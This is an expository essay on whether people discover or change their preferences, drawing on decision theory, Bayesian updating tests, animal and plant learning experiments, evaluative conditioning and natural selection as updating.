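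This is an *as-if representation*, a model that reproduces behaviour whether or not it matches the underlying mechanism. Kreps describes the person as choosing as if she were uncertain about her future tastes. She may expect to learn tomorrow which dish suits a taste she has had all along, or she may expect her taste to change at random overnight. The calculation is the same in both cases because the formula doesn't include where tomorrow's taste comes from.

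It doesn't fix the probabilities either. Suppose the meat mood has probability 0.2 and makes steak worth 25 and fish 5, while the fish mood has probability 0.8 and makes steak worth 2.5 and fish 5. The three restaurants are again worth 7, 5 and 9. In *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Sadowski (2013) criticizes standard models of menu choice in general because they cannot separate tastes from beliefs. To separate them, he lets the choice of menu depend on something everybody can observe. The woman might book one restaurant for hot weather and another for cold.

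Gorno and Natenzon show in *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility* that any ranking that never places a menu lower for having more options also fits someone who is extremely pessimistic about her own future tastes. She need not assign probabilities to those tastes. Their result doesn't need Kreps's second condition.

An observer can find the probabilities by also watching what she orders at the restaurant. Ahn and Sarver, in *Preference for flexibility and random choice*, combine choices between menus with later choices from them. The first set of numbers is right if she orders steak on half of such evenings, and the second is right if she orders it on one evening in five. This works when she correctly anticipates her later choices, and their main theorem characterises the behaviour of such a person. Sadowski and Krishna (2014), in *Dynamic preference for flexibility*, extend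 the method over time, using behaviour to identify how a person's beliefs about her future tastes change. But an observer who knows that she will want steak half the time still can't tell whether she will find out that she wants it or come to want it.

### Choices that reveal expected learning

An observer can't tell what each dish is worth to the person choosing, so Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues (2014) use bets instead in *A Theory of Subjective Learning*. An *act* pays a stated amount in each state of the world, and a menu is a set of acts from which the person will choose later. They consider three acts and two states. Act $f$ pays 1 in the first state and nothing in the second, $g$ does the reverse, and $h$ pays 3/4 in both.

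Suppose someone thinks the two states equally likely. What she expects to find out before choosing shows up in the value she puts on each menu:

| What she expects before choosing | Only $h$ | $f$ and $g$ | All three |
|---|---|---|---|
| No signal | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| An even chance of a signal that reveals the state | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.875 |
| A signal that is sure to reveal the state | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |

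She expects no useful signal if she gains nothing from adding the two bets to $h$. She is sure of getting one if she already has the two bets and gains nothing from adding $h$.

In general, let $\pi$ be a posterior she might reach, and $p$ her probabilities for reaching the various posteriors. The value of a menu $F$ is

$$V(F)=\int\max_{f\in F}\Big(\sum_s f(s)\,\pi(s)\Big)\,dp(\pi)$$

Dillenberger and colleagues prove that her choices fit this formula exactly when they satisfy six conditions, and that only one $p$ fits. The rescaling that worked for steak and fish fails here because the probabilities in each posterior must sum to 1.

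One of the six conditions, called *domination*, excludes certain changes of taste. If a menu already contains an act that pays at least as much as $g$ in every state, adding $g$ must not make the menu more valuable. A woman who thought she might come to prefer smaller payoffs would want to keep $g$, which would violate the condition.

Other changes also meet this condition. In the earlier horse race, the smudged photograph raised a woman's probability that the grey horse had won from 0.5 to 0.8, and she bought a ticket. Suppose instead that her probability stays at 0.5, but she comes to care four times as much about money if the grey horse won as if it lost. She will accept and refuse the same bets on the race as if her probability had risen to 0.8. Expected utility multiplies probabilities by utilities, so multiplying the utilities in one state by 4 affects her choices in the same way as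 multiplying the odds of that state by 4. In *"Bayes' Theorem" for Utility*, Tesfatsion proposes a rule for updating utilities that is analogous to Bayes's theorem and doesn't require updating probabilities. Dillenberger and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by treating payoffs as already measured by their worth to the person.

Dillenberger and colleagues' example of insider trading shows what this assumption does. A company offers an employee either stock that he can't sell before a public announcement or stock that he can. If he expects only public news, the right to sell early at the market price is worth nothing to him. If he expects private news, the right has value, so his reluctance to accept restricted stock may reveal that he expects such news. They note that unscheduled public news would also make the right valuable, and they correct for this by charging a price for it. An employee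 who thinks he might soon want cash for a house would also value the right to sell early, so he would look just as suspicious.

Choices can also show whether what she learns depends only on the state of the world. Take $f$ as before and let $g$ now pay 1/2 in both states. If she will learn the true state, choosing later between $f$ and $g$ is worth 0.75, the same as committing now to $f$ in the first state and $g$ in the second. Suppose instead that a noisy signal will leave her either 90 percent sure of the first state or 90 percent sure of the second. Choosing later is then worth ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.5 = 0.7. Committing state by state can only be worth 0.75, 0.5 or 0.25, so no commitment matches it. Dillenberger and colleagues prove that an exact match always exists if and only if her signals form a partition of the states, meaning that the state determines what she will learn.

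Menu choices can also show that a person doesn't trust a coming change in her beliefs. If the woman in the horse-race example knows that the pill provides no information, she would pay to have the betting shop closed before she takes it, whereas she would want the shop open if she expected to see the photograph. Someone who avoids a larger menu because she foresees what she would choose from it does not regard the coming change as learning. The test shows only what she expects, however, since a woman who mistakes the pill for a truth drug would also want the shop open.

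### Learning one's own taste

Richard Cyert and Morris DeGroot proposed in 1975 that people may be uncertain about their own utility functions and learn about them by Bayes's theorem. Their theory, *adaptive utility*, treats a person's true taste as an unknown quantity $\theta$. The utility she expects from a reward $r$ is an average over the tastes she might have:

$$\sum_\theta P(\theta)\,u(r\mid\theta)$$

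Suppose a woman buys one piece of fruit for lunch every day. She knows that an apple is worth 5 to her, but she has never eaten a banana, which she thinks is equally likely to be worth 8 or 1. For a single lunch she would choose the apple, since a banana is worth 4.5 on average. Over ten lunches, apples alone give her 50. If she tries a banana on the first day, she gets either 10 × 8 = 80 or 1 + 9 × 5 = 46, which averages 63. *Some Examples of Adaptive Utility* (Cyert and DeGroot, 1987) describes such early exploration as an investment that yields information.

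Tülin Erdem and Michael Keane fitted a model of this kind to detergent purchases by 3,000 American households, allowing for buyers who were unsure how much they would like each brand. A version in which households tried brands partly to learn about them did slightly better than one in which they only wanted the best detergent today. This is some evidence that people explore, but it doesn't show that trying a detergent revealed a preference they already had.

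The fruit buyer's choices also can't show whether she discovered a taste or acquired one. Suppose her first banana is equally likely to create a liking for bananas or a dislike of them. She still expects 63 from trying one and 50 from apples, so she tries one. Afterwards she either keeps buying bananas or goes back to apples, just as she would if she had discovered a taste. Her average expectation for the next banana is also the same before and after the trial, so conservation of expected evidence can't distinguish the two cases.

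Cyert and DeGroot's theory also has a difficulty with scale, because it requires comparing the 8 she would enjoy as a banana lover with the 5 she gets from apples under either taste. Measuring these numbers from her choices would require offering her gambles in which the prize includes having a particular taste, which a fruit seller can't do.

### Stable tastes

In 1977 the economists George Stigler and Gary Becker argued that economists should treat tastes as stable over time and much the same from person to person. On their account, what looks like a change of taste is usually a change in prices, income or skill. Music is one of their examples. Suppose a man gets 2 units of enjoyment from an hour of television and 1 from an hour of opera, because he can't follow opera. After a season of going to the opera, he gets 3 units from an hour of it. He now prefers opera to television, though he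 values a unit of enjoyment as he did before. Stigler and Becker treat his ability to enjoy opera as a kind of capital that he has built up by listening.

They did not claim to have proved that tastes never change. They thought the assumption was useful because an economist who can explain any puzzle by a change of taste has little reason to look for its cause. This is a fair point about method, but their account resembles the fixed goal of the child who likes hearing "banker". Both keep preferences stable by letting the value of an outcome depend on what happened earlier. If an economist can always add another kind of capital, no sequence of choices could show that the man's tastes had changed.

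The claim becomes testable if one limits what the fixed function may depend on. *Freedom, Wealth and Adaptive Preferences* (2013) considers people whose tastes depend on what they already have. An *improvement sequence* is a series of moves, each of which the person counts as an improvement by her tastes at the time. Suppose a man moves to the country because he longs for quiet, then back to town because he longs for company. His improvements have led back to where he started, and no fixed ranking of town and country explains both moves. The paper proves that if improvements never lead back to where they started, and preferences meet some regularity conditions, then there is a single fixed function $V$ for which $V(y)>V(x)$ indicates that the person can get from $x$ to $y$ by improvements.

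Circular choices can refute the claim that the man has a fixed ranking of places, though Stigler and Becker could reply that his tastes stayed the same and his stock of patience with cows ran out. If his choices aren't circular, an observer can describe them with a fixed function even if his tastes changed at every step.

### Tastes that an experience creates

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues that some experiences both teach people something they could not otherwise know and change what they care about. Becoming a parent is her best-known example. A woman without children can read about parenthood and ask her friends, but according to Paul she can't know what having her own child will be like, and having the child may also give her new preferences. To apply adaptive utility, the woman would list her possible tastes and assign a number to how much she would enjoy parenthood under each. Paul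 argues that she doesn't know enough to assign those numbers.

An economist can still write down numbers that reproduce the woman's choice. But if Paul is right, those numbers don't describe an opinion she held beforehand and then corrected. Someone who agrees with Paul can accept every as-if representation in this field and still deny that new parents have discovered a preference they already had.

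The way people ordinarily talk doesn't settle whether they discover their preferences or change them. A man who says "I thought I wanted to be a lawyer, but I didn't" describes a mistaken belief about himself, while one who says "I used to care about winning, and now I don't" describes a change. The first man's description may be wrong, since he may have learned only what legal work is like. And even if people's minds treat their values as a hidden fact and gather evidence about it, there may be no such fact, just as a detective can gather evidence about a murderer when the death was an accident.

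A record of what someone enjoyed may not even settle whether they were mistaken about a preference or the preference changed. Suppose a woman who loves singing stops enjoying it while she has a fever. She could say that the illness hid her real love of singing, or that she only ever loved singing when well. A record of her enjoyment on every day of her life would fit both descriptions.

Uninfluenceability suggests testing whether the circumstances of the first banana affect whether the woman ends up liking bananas, once she has eaten enough to know. They shouldn't if the taste was there beforehand. An experimenter could give some people their first banana at a party and others theirs in a dentist's waiting room. If the two groups still differed after a year of eating bananas in similar conditions, the setting would have helped to create the taste. If they didn't differ, the result would fit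 a discovered taste, but also a process that creates likings at random regardless of the setting. *Preference Discovery* is part of the experimental literature on whether people discover their tastes through experience.

### Choices that can refute Bayesian updating

Beliefs are easier to study in experiments than preferences, because experimenters can choose the facts and pay everybody the same prize for a correct answer. Even so, the economists Eran Shmaya and Leeat Yariv showed in 2016 that many such experiments can't refute Bayesian updating. If nothing restricts what subjects may believe about the experiment's design, any pattern of responses is consistent with Bayesian updating.

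Suppose a subject gives probability 0.5 to an urn being mostly red. The experimenter hands her a card that reports one draw, and her probability rises to 0.6 if the card reads "red" and 0.8 if it reads "blue". Her average posterior can still equal her prior if she thought the experimenter might hand her no card, which would have lowered her probability to 0.1. Being given a card is then evidence in itself, and the experimenter never sees the case that offsets the two increases.

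Updating has testable consequences when the protocol restricts these conjectures, for instance by producing the information in front of the subject. Suppose she accepts that exactly one of several signals will appear and that each has some chance of appearing. Bayesian updating then requires the averaging condition from superconditioning, with every weight above zero. The weights are her own probabilities for the signals, which may differ from the experimenter's. For any single claim, her present probability must lie strictly between the lowest and highest probabilities she might hold after seeing the signal, unless all of those equal her present one. A subject who watches the draw and moves from 0.5 to either 0.6 or 0.8, depending on the signal, fails this test.

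An experimenter who sees only choices can sometimes test whether a subject's current probability equals the average of the probabilities she expects to have later. Suppose she strictly prefers to bet on "mostly red" before a draw, but would strictly prefer to bet on "mostly blue" after either colour, with equal prizes. Her probability for "mostly red" is above 1/2 now and below 1/2 after every possible draw, so the average of her later probabilities can't equal her current one. But if she would bet on "mostly red" before the draw and after either colour, the experimenter can't tell from these choices whether her belief changed.

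### When the observer doesn't know how well she chooses

All these results assume that people usually choose what they want. Without that assumption, any reward function fits any policy given a suitable planner, as Armstrong and Mindermann proved. A policy specifies what a person does after every history, so their theorem also covers everything she does while apparently learning. If the fruit buyer tries one banana and then buys bananas for years, she may have discovered that she likes them, or she may have hated them all along and become steadily worse at avoiding them.

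One reply is to assume that people get better at choosing as they repeat a choice. Suppose a toddler is offered a cupcake and a cricket fifty times and ends up always taking the cupcake. On this assumption, her later choices are better evidence of what she likes than her earlier ones. The assumption is much weaker than perfect rationality, but it rules out, without argument, the fruit buyer who gets worse at choosing. It could also mislead an observer about someone who is forming a bad habit.

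Another reply is that the argument against simplicity would apply equally to physics. Physicists divide their observations into laws and starting conditions. A short description of events could be split between the two in odd ways, yet nobody concludes that simplicity is useless in physics. Simplicity may never have been meant for choosing between splits of the same description, but a helper, unlike a physicist, needs the right split.

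One can also look inside the chooser. Suppose a chess program goes to great lengths to keep its bishops. It may be trying to keep them for their own sake, or it may be trying to win and overestimating what bishops are worth. Its moves in ordinary games could be the same either way. The code might contain a number that rates bishops too highly, but someone would still have to decide whether that number is part of the goal or part of the method for reaching it. The code would help more if it also showed that the program revises the number after losing.

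The additional data that separate the cases therefore always come with an assumption:

| What the observer can't tell apart | What separates them | What he has to assume |
|---|---|---|
| A learner and an agent with a fixed goal | Choices that vary with what the agent hears | The goal concerns outcomes, not the words heard |
| A likely mild taste and an unlikely strong one | Later choices from the menu | She correctly anticipates those choices |
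| Expected news and an expected change of taste | Choices between menus of bets | The worth of each payoff is known |
| A discovered taste and a created one | First experiences in randomly chosen settings | Any created taste would depend on the setting |
| Bayesian and non-Bayesian updating | Responses to every signal that could appear | She understands how the signals arise |

Choices alone can't confirm the last column. If a woman dreads choice but her planner always picks the worst option by her own preferences, she would book the restaurant with both dishes, and the observer would record a preference for flexibility.

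## Experiments on animals and plants, and the case of natural selection

An experimenter, unlike an observer of choices, can decide what the subject experiences. If two groups of rats differ only in what happened to them last week, and they behave differently this week, last week's experience caused the difference. Psychologists study learning in animals through comparisons like this, and most of their textbooks define learning as a change in behaviour due to experience.

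In its simplest form, the behavioural criterion counts any change in behaviour caused by experience as learning. This is too wide, because it includes someone jumping at a loud bang, who hasn't learned anything by jumping. It is also too narrow, because an animal can know something for days without showing it.

### Rats with no reason to hurry

In 1930 the psychologists Edward Tolman and Charles Honzik ran three groups of rats through a maze once a day and counted their errors. One group found food at the end every day, and its errors fell steadily. A second group never found food. According to Macmillan's *Latent Learning*, a textbook chart of the results, these rats improved only a little over the 17 days. The third group found food only from day 11 onwards. Its errors dropped sharply on day 12, and Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze* reports that from then on it did as well as the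 group that had always found food.

A single meal on day 11 can't have taught these rats the whole maze, because rats fed from the start needed many days to reach the same level. The late-fed rats must have learned much of the route while wandering about, and used it once there was food to reach. Tolman called this *latent learning*, and Ormrod (2008) gives it as an example of learning without a change in behaviour.

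The experiment is weaker evidence for another common claim, that the rats learned without any reward. Rats that never found food still improved slightly, so something else, such as leaving the maze after each run, may have rewarded them a little.

### Inside the animal or outside it

One response is to define learning as a lasting change inside the organism, which affects behaviour only when other conditions, such as hunger, are right. Under this definition, the rats had learned by day 10, however they behaved. *Learning*, an article on competing definitions, describes both approaches in the classic theories. Behaviourists defined learning as changed behaviour, while Jean Piaget looked for it in changes to a child's mental schemas.

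Defining learning as an inner change makes it hard to identify, because it isn't clear exactly what changes inside a rat that learns a maze, or how to detect it. Researchers end up watching behaviour and treating it as a sign of the hidden change. Such definitions have also misled researchers. In *classical conditioning*, an animal comes to respond to one thing because another has accompanied it. Until the early 1970s, many psychologists identified this with the unconscious forming of links between a stimulus and a response. When experiments found little evidence that adult humans form links this way, many psychologists lost interest in conditioning, although nobody had shown that pairing two things has no effect on what people do.

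The psychologist Jan De Houwer and his colleagues use a narrower definition that still doesn't rely on mechanisms inside the animal. They define learning as a change in an organism's behaviour caused by regularities in its environment. A regularity is anything more than one stimulus at one moment, such as a sound that keeps recurring, a light that comes with food, or a lever that delivers food when pressed. Jumping at a single loud bang therefore doesn't count as learning. Behaviour includes any observable response, including salivation and electrical activity in the brain. The cause doesn't have to be present when the behaviour changes, so what the rats encountered in the first ten days can have caused what they did on day 12.

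This definition still has trouble with some of Tolman's rats. De Houwer and his colleagues hold that we can say an animal has learned only after its behaviour has changed at least once. A rat from the third group that died on day 10 would never have counted as having learned, though it presumably knew as much about the maze as its companions. A defender could reply that the companions show what it would have done for food. But anyone who says what the rat would have done is already saying something about the state it was in.

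The definition also doesn't require the change to be an improvement, or the animal to discover anything true. By this definition, the grandmother learned when her grandson's clean plate led her to keep serving jam, whatever his actual preference was.

### Tired muscles, dull senses and growing up

Behaviour can change for many reasons other than learning. *Learning in Plants* lists development, fatigue, adaptation and daily rhythms. Suppose a snail pulls in its tentacle when somebody touches it, but stops after twenty touches. It may have learned to ignore a harmless touch, which psychologists call *habituation*. But its muscles may instead be tired, or the nerve endings in the tentacle may have temporarily stopped responding (*sensory adaptation*).

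The experimenter can tap the snail's shell to find out whether tired muscles or nerve endings made it stop reacting to gentle touches. If it pulls in its tentacle as hard as ever, its muscles aren't tired. If it then starts reacting to gentle touches again, sooner than rest would explain, its nerve endings weren't tired either, because a tap on the shell wouldn't have revived them.

Ruling out growth requires a different control. Newborn babies close their hand when something touches the palm, and they lose this reflex as they get older. The reflex might fade because of repeated touching, or because the brain matures on its own schedule. Its loss counts as learning only if the touching causes it. In principle, an experimenter could vary how often babies' palms are touched, keep everything else the same, and see whether the reflex fades at a different age.

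Even when experience is responsible, it may be unclear which part of it mattered. A dog that salivates at a light after the light has come with food may be responding to the pairing, or so much food may have made it readier to salivate at anything. To check, the experimenter gives a second dog as many lights and as much food, but never together. If only the first dog salivates at the light, the pairing made the difference.

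### Learning to like things

Experimenters use the same logic to change people's tastes. *Associative learning of likes and dislikes* (2001) defines *evaluative conditioning* as a change in how much someone likes a thing, caused by its appearing together with pleasant or unpleasant things. This is the main laboratory version of preference learning.

*Learning to Dislike Chocolate* reports an experiment with 102 people. The experimenters conditioned one group to dislike chocolate and used the other as a control. On a scale comparing chocolate with fruit, the control group averaged 0.60 and the conditioned group −1.43. The difference was 1.28 standard deviations, so the average conditioned person scored below about 90 percent of the control group. On an implicit test, which estimates liking without asking about it, the difference was 0.48 standard deviations.

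Most attempts to change existing attitudes or habits achieve far less. *Evaluative conditioning interventions* (2025) combines 505 results from studies with 23,845 participants. The average effect was 0.21 standard deviations, which moves a person from the middle of the control group to about its 58th percentile. Effects were smaller after a delay. There were some signs that successful studies were more likely to be published, but the results varied too much to be certain.

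Subjects are randomly assigned to receive the conditioning, so the experimenters can say that the pairing caused the change. Random assignment also suggests that the subjects didn't discover a taste they already had. The pairings play the same part as the party and the dentist's waiting room in the imagined banana experiment. If they produce a lasting change in liking, that is good evidence of learning in De Houwer's sense and, for the same reason, poor evidence that the subjects discovered an existing taste.

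But the subjects may have noticed what the experimenters kept showing them, guessed why, and given the answers they thought were wanted, without acquiring a dislike. Psychologists call the cues that give away an experiment's purpose *demand characteristics*. When the chocolate experimenters asked people what the study was for, five had worked it out, and excluding them didn't change the main pattern of results. This is somewhat reassuring, though people who play along may not admit it.

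*Experimental Evidence That Demand Characteristics Do Not Play a Dominant Role in the Evaluative Conditioning Effect* (2024) tests the suspicion by changing what participants believe the researchers expect. This hardly altered the effect. People came to like a thing more when it was paired with something pleasant, even if they thought the researchers expected the contrast to make it seem worse. In *The Role of Awareness and Demand in Evaluative Learning* (2025), Van Dessel, Hughes and colleagues studied food brands and found that guessing the hypothesis made only a small difference. The wish to comply with the experimenter mattered only for brands that people already knew. Noticing the regularity mattered much more, and most of the effects depended on it.

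Corneille is unconvinced by this evidence in *Recent evidence dismissing the role of demand characteristics in evaluative conditioning effects*. He points out that psychologists first dismissed the demand explanation because people seemed to acquire likings without noticing the pairings, and that careful tests have since found little support for this unconscious effect. One such test, *Incidental Attitude Formation via the Surveillance Task*, repeated a well-known experiment with 1,478 adults, who saw the pairs while busy watching for something else. It found a small effect after excluding people who counted as aware of the pairings by the original standard, but no effect under three other standards.

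A woman who notices that chocolate keeps appearing with disgusting pictures might come to dislike chocolate, conclude that it is probably bad for her, or conclude that the experimenter wants a low rating. The pairings cause each of these reactions, and each lowers her rating, so De Houwer's definition counts them all as learning. But if she is only obliging the experimenter, she has learned something about the experimenter and her taste hasn't changed. To test whether it has, someone would have to measure her preference when she has nobody to please, for example by looking at what she buys a month later. The smaller effects after a delay are a reason to doubt that tastes changed, although a real dislike can also fade.

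The formal criteria are awkward to apply to her because a liking isn't a probability. If she knows how the experiment works, she can foresee that she will like chocolate less next week, and this is no more irrational than foreseeing that she will be hungry. But she would be making a mistake if she planned to treat her new dislike as evidence that chocolate is bad, because she would then be sure in advance that the evidence will favour that conclusion, which conservation of expected evidence rules out.

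### Peas in a maze

The claim that peas can learn has run into a problem with how untrained plants behave, rather than with subjects trying to please the experimenter. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2016), in *Learning by Association in Plants*, grew 45 pea seedlings in the dark, each inside a tube that forked into two arms. Seedlings grow towards blue light without training, but a fan does not seem to affect their direction. In a pilot with 30 seedlings and a light on both arms, a fan on one arm had no detectable effect.

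A fan blew for 90 minutes, three times a day for three days. Each time, a blue light came on an hour after the fan started and stayed on for an hour. The light was always on the same arm as the fan for some seedlings and always on the opposite arm for the others. The experimenters kept switching the sides, so only the fan's position indicated where the light would be.

On the fourth day, when the seedlings had nearly reached the fork, 26 of them got the fan without the light. The experimenters placed the fan so that a seedling following its signal would grow away from the arm where the light had last shone. The other 19, the controls, got neither fan nor light, and all grew towards that arm. Of the 13 seedlings previously exposed to the fan and light on the same arm, 8 (62 percent) grew towards the fan, and of the 13 exposed to them on opposite arms, 9 (69 percent) grew away from it. Chance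 alone would rarely produce differences from the controls as large as these (p = 0.0027 and p = 0.0017).

This comparison shows that the fan changed how the seedlings grew, but not that they followed its signal. The fan may have disturbed the seedlings so that they stopped responding to where the light had last been and grew in either direction at random. About half would then grow in the trained direction, and 17 or more out of 26 would do so about 8 percent of the time. In a second experiment, 11 of 18 seedlings that trained during their normal daytime grew towards the fan. Together with the 17 of 26 in the first experiment, that makes 28 of 44, and random growth would produce a total at least that high about 5 percent of the time. The results favour learning, but much less strongly than the published p-values suggest.

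Markel (2020), in *Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants*, called this possibility "fan-induced amnesia" and repeated the experiment with extra controls and more plants. An otherwise uninvolved observer scored the results. The trained seedlings did not differ significantly from their controls, whether the fan and light shared an arm (61 plants against 60, p = 0.335) or not (42 against 40, p = 0.387). About 40 percent of the plants were excluded because they grew too fast or too slowly.

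But Markel's control plants also behaved differently from the original ones, with only a slight tendency to grow towards where light had last appeared. Gagliano, Vyazovskiy and colleagues (2020) argued in *Comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that this made the experiment unsuitable, because a plant can't be expected to follow a fan that predicts light if light doesn't reliably attract it. In their own second experiment, seedlings trained at the wrong time of their daily cycle also showed neither reliable growth towards the light nor any learning. They suspected that light had leaked between Markel's closely spaced mazes.

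Markel (2020) replied in *Response to comment on 'Lack of evidence for associative learning in pea plants'* that the lamp inside each maze still provided the vast majority of the light, though the close spacing raised the background level. Markel accepted that the weak response to light made learning harder to detect, but found the original controls more surprising. Most experiments on growth towards light use three hours or more of light from one side. In thale cress, a common laboratory plant, dark-grown seedlings have barely begun to bend after one hour. Yet all of the original control plants grew towards a light that shone for only one hour and had earlier shone from the other side too.

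The replication is therefore stronger evidence against the method's reliability than against plant learning. It also couldn't test the amnesia explanation well, because seedlings that mostly don't respond to the last light have little to forget. FORRT's *Learning by Association in Plants*, an entry in a database of replications, lists no other replication attempt. *Debunking a myth* cites a review of older studies, mostly from the 1960s, and the review found that nobody had replicated any of the positive results.

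*Short-term transcriptional memory and association-forming ability of tomato plants in response to ultrasound and drought stress stimuli* bases a newer claim on changes in gene activity after the plants experienced ultrasound and drought together. Whether this would be learning depends on whether gene activity counts as behaviour.

Even a successful replication with peas wouldn't show a plant acquiring a preference, because light attracted the plant from the start. The plant would have learned only where the light was going to be.

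### Natural selection as updating

In natural selection, no individual plant or animal has to change at all, so people seldom call it learning. Yet its basic equation has the same form as Bayes's theorem. Take a population of several types whose offspring resemble their parents. Type $i$ makes up a share $p_i$ of the population, and its *fitness* $f_i$ is its average number of offspring. Its share of the next generation is

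$$p_i'=\frac{p_i\,f_i}{\sum_j p_j\,f_j}$$

This is the *replicator equation* for a population with separate generations. Bayes's theorem gives the probability of a hypothesis $H_i$ after evidence $E$:

$$P(H_i\mid E)=\frac{P(H_i)\,P(E\mid H_i)}{\sum_j P(H_j)\,P(E\mid H_j)}$$

A type's share corresponds to a prior, and its fitness to a *likelihood*, the probability that a hypothesis gives to the evidence. With two types at 0.5 each and fitnesses of 3 and 1, the products are 1.5 and 0.5, so the new shares are 0.75 and 0.25. A person who gives two hypotheses probability 0.5 each, and then sees evidence that is three times as likely under one of them, gets the same numbers. Another such generation raises the fitter type's share to 0.9, just as a second, independent piece of equally strong evidence would raise the probability of the favored hypothesis to 0.9.

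Diaconis and Zabell proved that almost any single change of probabilities could have come from conditionalization, so one update is easy to match. It is harder to meet the requirement that the possible new probabilities, weighted by how likely each is, average out to the old one. Evidence that might raise a probability must therefore have some chance of lowering it, but fitness has no such restriction. A type that leaves three times as many offspring as its rival in every kind of year is sure to rise from 0.5 of the population to 0.75 in one generation, just as suspicion was sure to rise in the witch trials.

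A type's expected share can equal its current share when each type amounts to a forecast. For example, two types of desert plant might make equal numbers of seeds, some of which survive only in wet years and the rest only in dry years. Type A makes 60 percent wet-year seeds and type B makes 20 percent. If the types start with equal shares, a wet year raises A's share to 0.75 and a dry year lowers it to 1/3. If 40 percent of years are wet, which is the average of the two forecasts, A's expected share is 0.4 × 0.75 + 0.6 × 1/3 = 0.5, so it is unchanged. If 60 percent of years are wet, A tends to take over in the long run, and if 20 percent are, B does. The make-up of the population then tracks how often wet years occur, which the plants don't control.

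Mutation has no direct counterpart in Bayes's theorem. A hypothesis with probability zero stays at zero whatever the evidence, but mutation can produce a type that never existed before. Mutation between existing types is easier to describe in terms of changing beliefs. If there are two types and one offspring in ten differs in type from its parent, a share of 0.75 becomes 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7. A person with two hypotheses would do the same calculation if they thought there was a one-in-ten chance that the true hypothesis changed between generations.

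The comparison works less well when a type's fitness depends on how common it is. Consider a harmless butterfly species in which some individuals look like a poisonous species. Birds avoid these mimics while they are rare, but learn to eat them once they are common. Suppose the mimics are three times as fit as the others when they make up half the population, but equally fit when they make up three quarters. They then go from 0.5 to 0.75 in one generation and stay there. In Bayesian terms, the evidence would have stopped favouring a hypothesis because somebody had come to believe it, whereas the likelihood of evidence doesn't normally depend on anyone's confidence. Selection has no fixed fact about the best type to track here, because which type does best depends partly on how common the mimics are. The child whose parents disagree is in a similar position.

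Psychologists' definitions don't clearly settle whether natural selection is learning. De Houwer and his colleagues originally contrasted learning, in which an individual adapts during its lifetime, with the adaptation of a species over generations. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *A Broader Definition of Learning Could Help Stimulate Interdisciplinary Research*, De Houwer and Hughes have since widened the definition to cover systems in general, partly to help psychologists work with computer scientists and geneticists. A species could meet this wider definition, since regular features of its environment change how its members respond.

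The equation doesn't settle whether a process is learning either, because it holds for the desert plants, the butterflies and the type that wins in every kind of year. The desert plants have the best claim to be learning, since their shares follow the weather, but they track rainfall rather than a preference. Selection can also produce preferences. If animals with a taste for sugar leave more young, the taste spreads. But it spreads because it helps those animals breed, whether or not it matches anything they or their descendants already wanted.

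## Experiments and records of people's beliefs and tastes

A researcher can ask people how likely they think something is, and ask again the next day, but usually doesn't know what evidence they saw in between or what they should have concluded from it. Augenblick and Rabin (2021) give a test that works without this information. In *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, and Rational Updating*, they prove that if a person updates by Bayes's theorem, the amount she changes her mind must equal, on average, the amount her uncertainty falls.

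### Changing one's mind and becoming surer

Let $p$ be a person's probability for a claim. Her *uncertainty* is $p(1-p)$, which is 0.25 when $p$ is 0.5 and zero when she is sure either way. Her *movement* is the sum of her squared changes in $p$. Over any period, her expected movement equals the expected fall in her uncertainty.

The proof takes one line of algebra. If her probability goes from $p$ to $p'$, the movement minus the fall in uncertainty is

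$$(p'-p)^2-\big[p(1-p)-p'(1-p')\big]=(2p-1)(p-p')$$

The average of $p'$ is $p$ by conservation of expected evidence, so the right-hand side averages to zero. A longer record is a sum of such steps.

Suppose a woman following an election gives one party a probability of 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.5 again, then 0.8. Her movement is the sum of the squared changes, 3 × 0.3² = 0.27. Her uncertainty has fallen from 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 to 0.8 × 0.2 = 0.16, a reduction of only 0.09.

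These numbers don't prove that she was dithering, even though they look like it. She may have read three independent polls, each with an 80 percent chance of favouring the eventual winner, and the second may have disagreed with the other two. Bayes's theorem would then give exactly these numbers, and polls come out in this order 8 percent of the time. All three polls agree 52 percent of the time. Her probability for the party they favour then goes from 0.5 to 0.8, 0.94 and 0.98, with a movement of 0.11 and a reduction of 0.23. Over all the possible sequences, movement and reduction both average about 0.165. Mixed news can therefore explain why movement exceeds reduction on one path, but not why it would do so on average over many paths.

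A single path of beliefs is evidence against Bayesian updating only if it moves a great deal. In the working-paper version of the article, Augenblick and Rabin (2019) show that a Bayesian who starts at 0.5 and eventually learns the answer has at most a 5 percent chance of total movement above about 2.07. She would have to go from 0.5 to 0.8 and back twelve times to exceed that. A Bayesian's path can also have almost no movement, so a small total is never evidence against Bayesian updating. For example, an observer may know that a politician will lose only if he makes a gaffe before election day. As the days pass without one, her confidence that he will win can rise to certainty in steps so small that their squares add up to almost nothing.

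Augenblick and Rabin applied the test to 593,218 probabilities that 3,408 volunteer forecasters gave for 291 geopolitical events between 2011 and 2014. They added the outcome to the end of each record. Movement exceeded the reduction in uncertainty by 20 percent. The excess was partly a personal trait, since people who moved too much in the first half of a year tended to do so in the second half. The correlation between the two halves was 0.23 for all forecasters and 0.71 for those who made more reports than average.

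Prices on the betting exchange Betfair came closer to the rule. During sports matches they moved 4.6 percent too much, or 1.2 percent too much when the smallest trades were excluded. A baseball website's algorithm, which estimates each team's chance of winning after every play, moved about 7 percent too little, possibly because it relies on the previous ten years of games, which may be out of date. A forecaster can fail the test and still be useful. Augenblick and Rabin describe the algorithm's forecasts as well calibrated, meaning that teams it gives a 70 percent chance win about 70 percent of the time.

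Careless reporting can also look like excess movement, because an error in one report usually disappears in the next. For such errors alone to explain the forecasters' excess, someone who really believed the probability was 0.5 would have to give answers with a standard deviation of 0.13. Augenblick and Rabin think this is implausibly high. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), which applies the test to language models, treats such errors as something to correct for.

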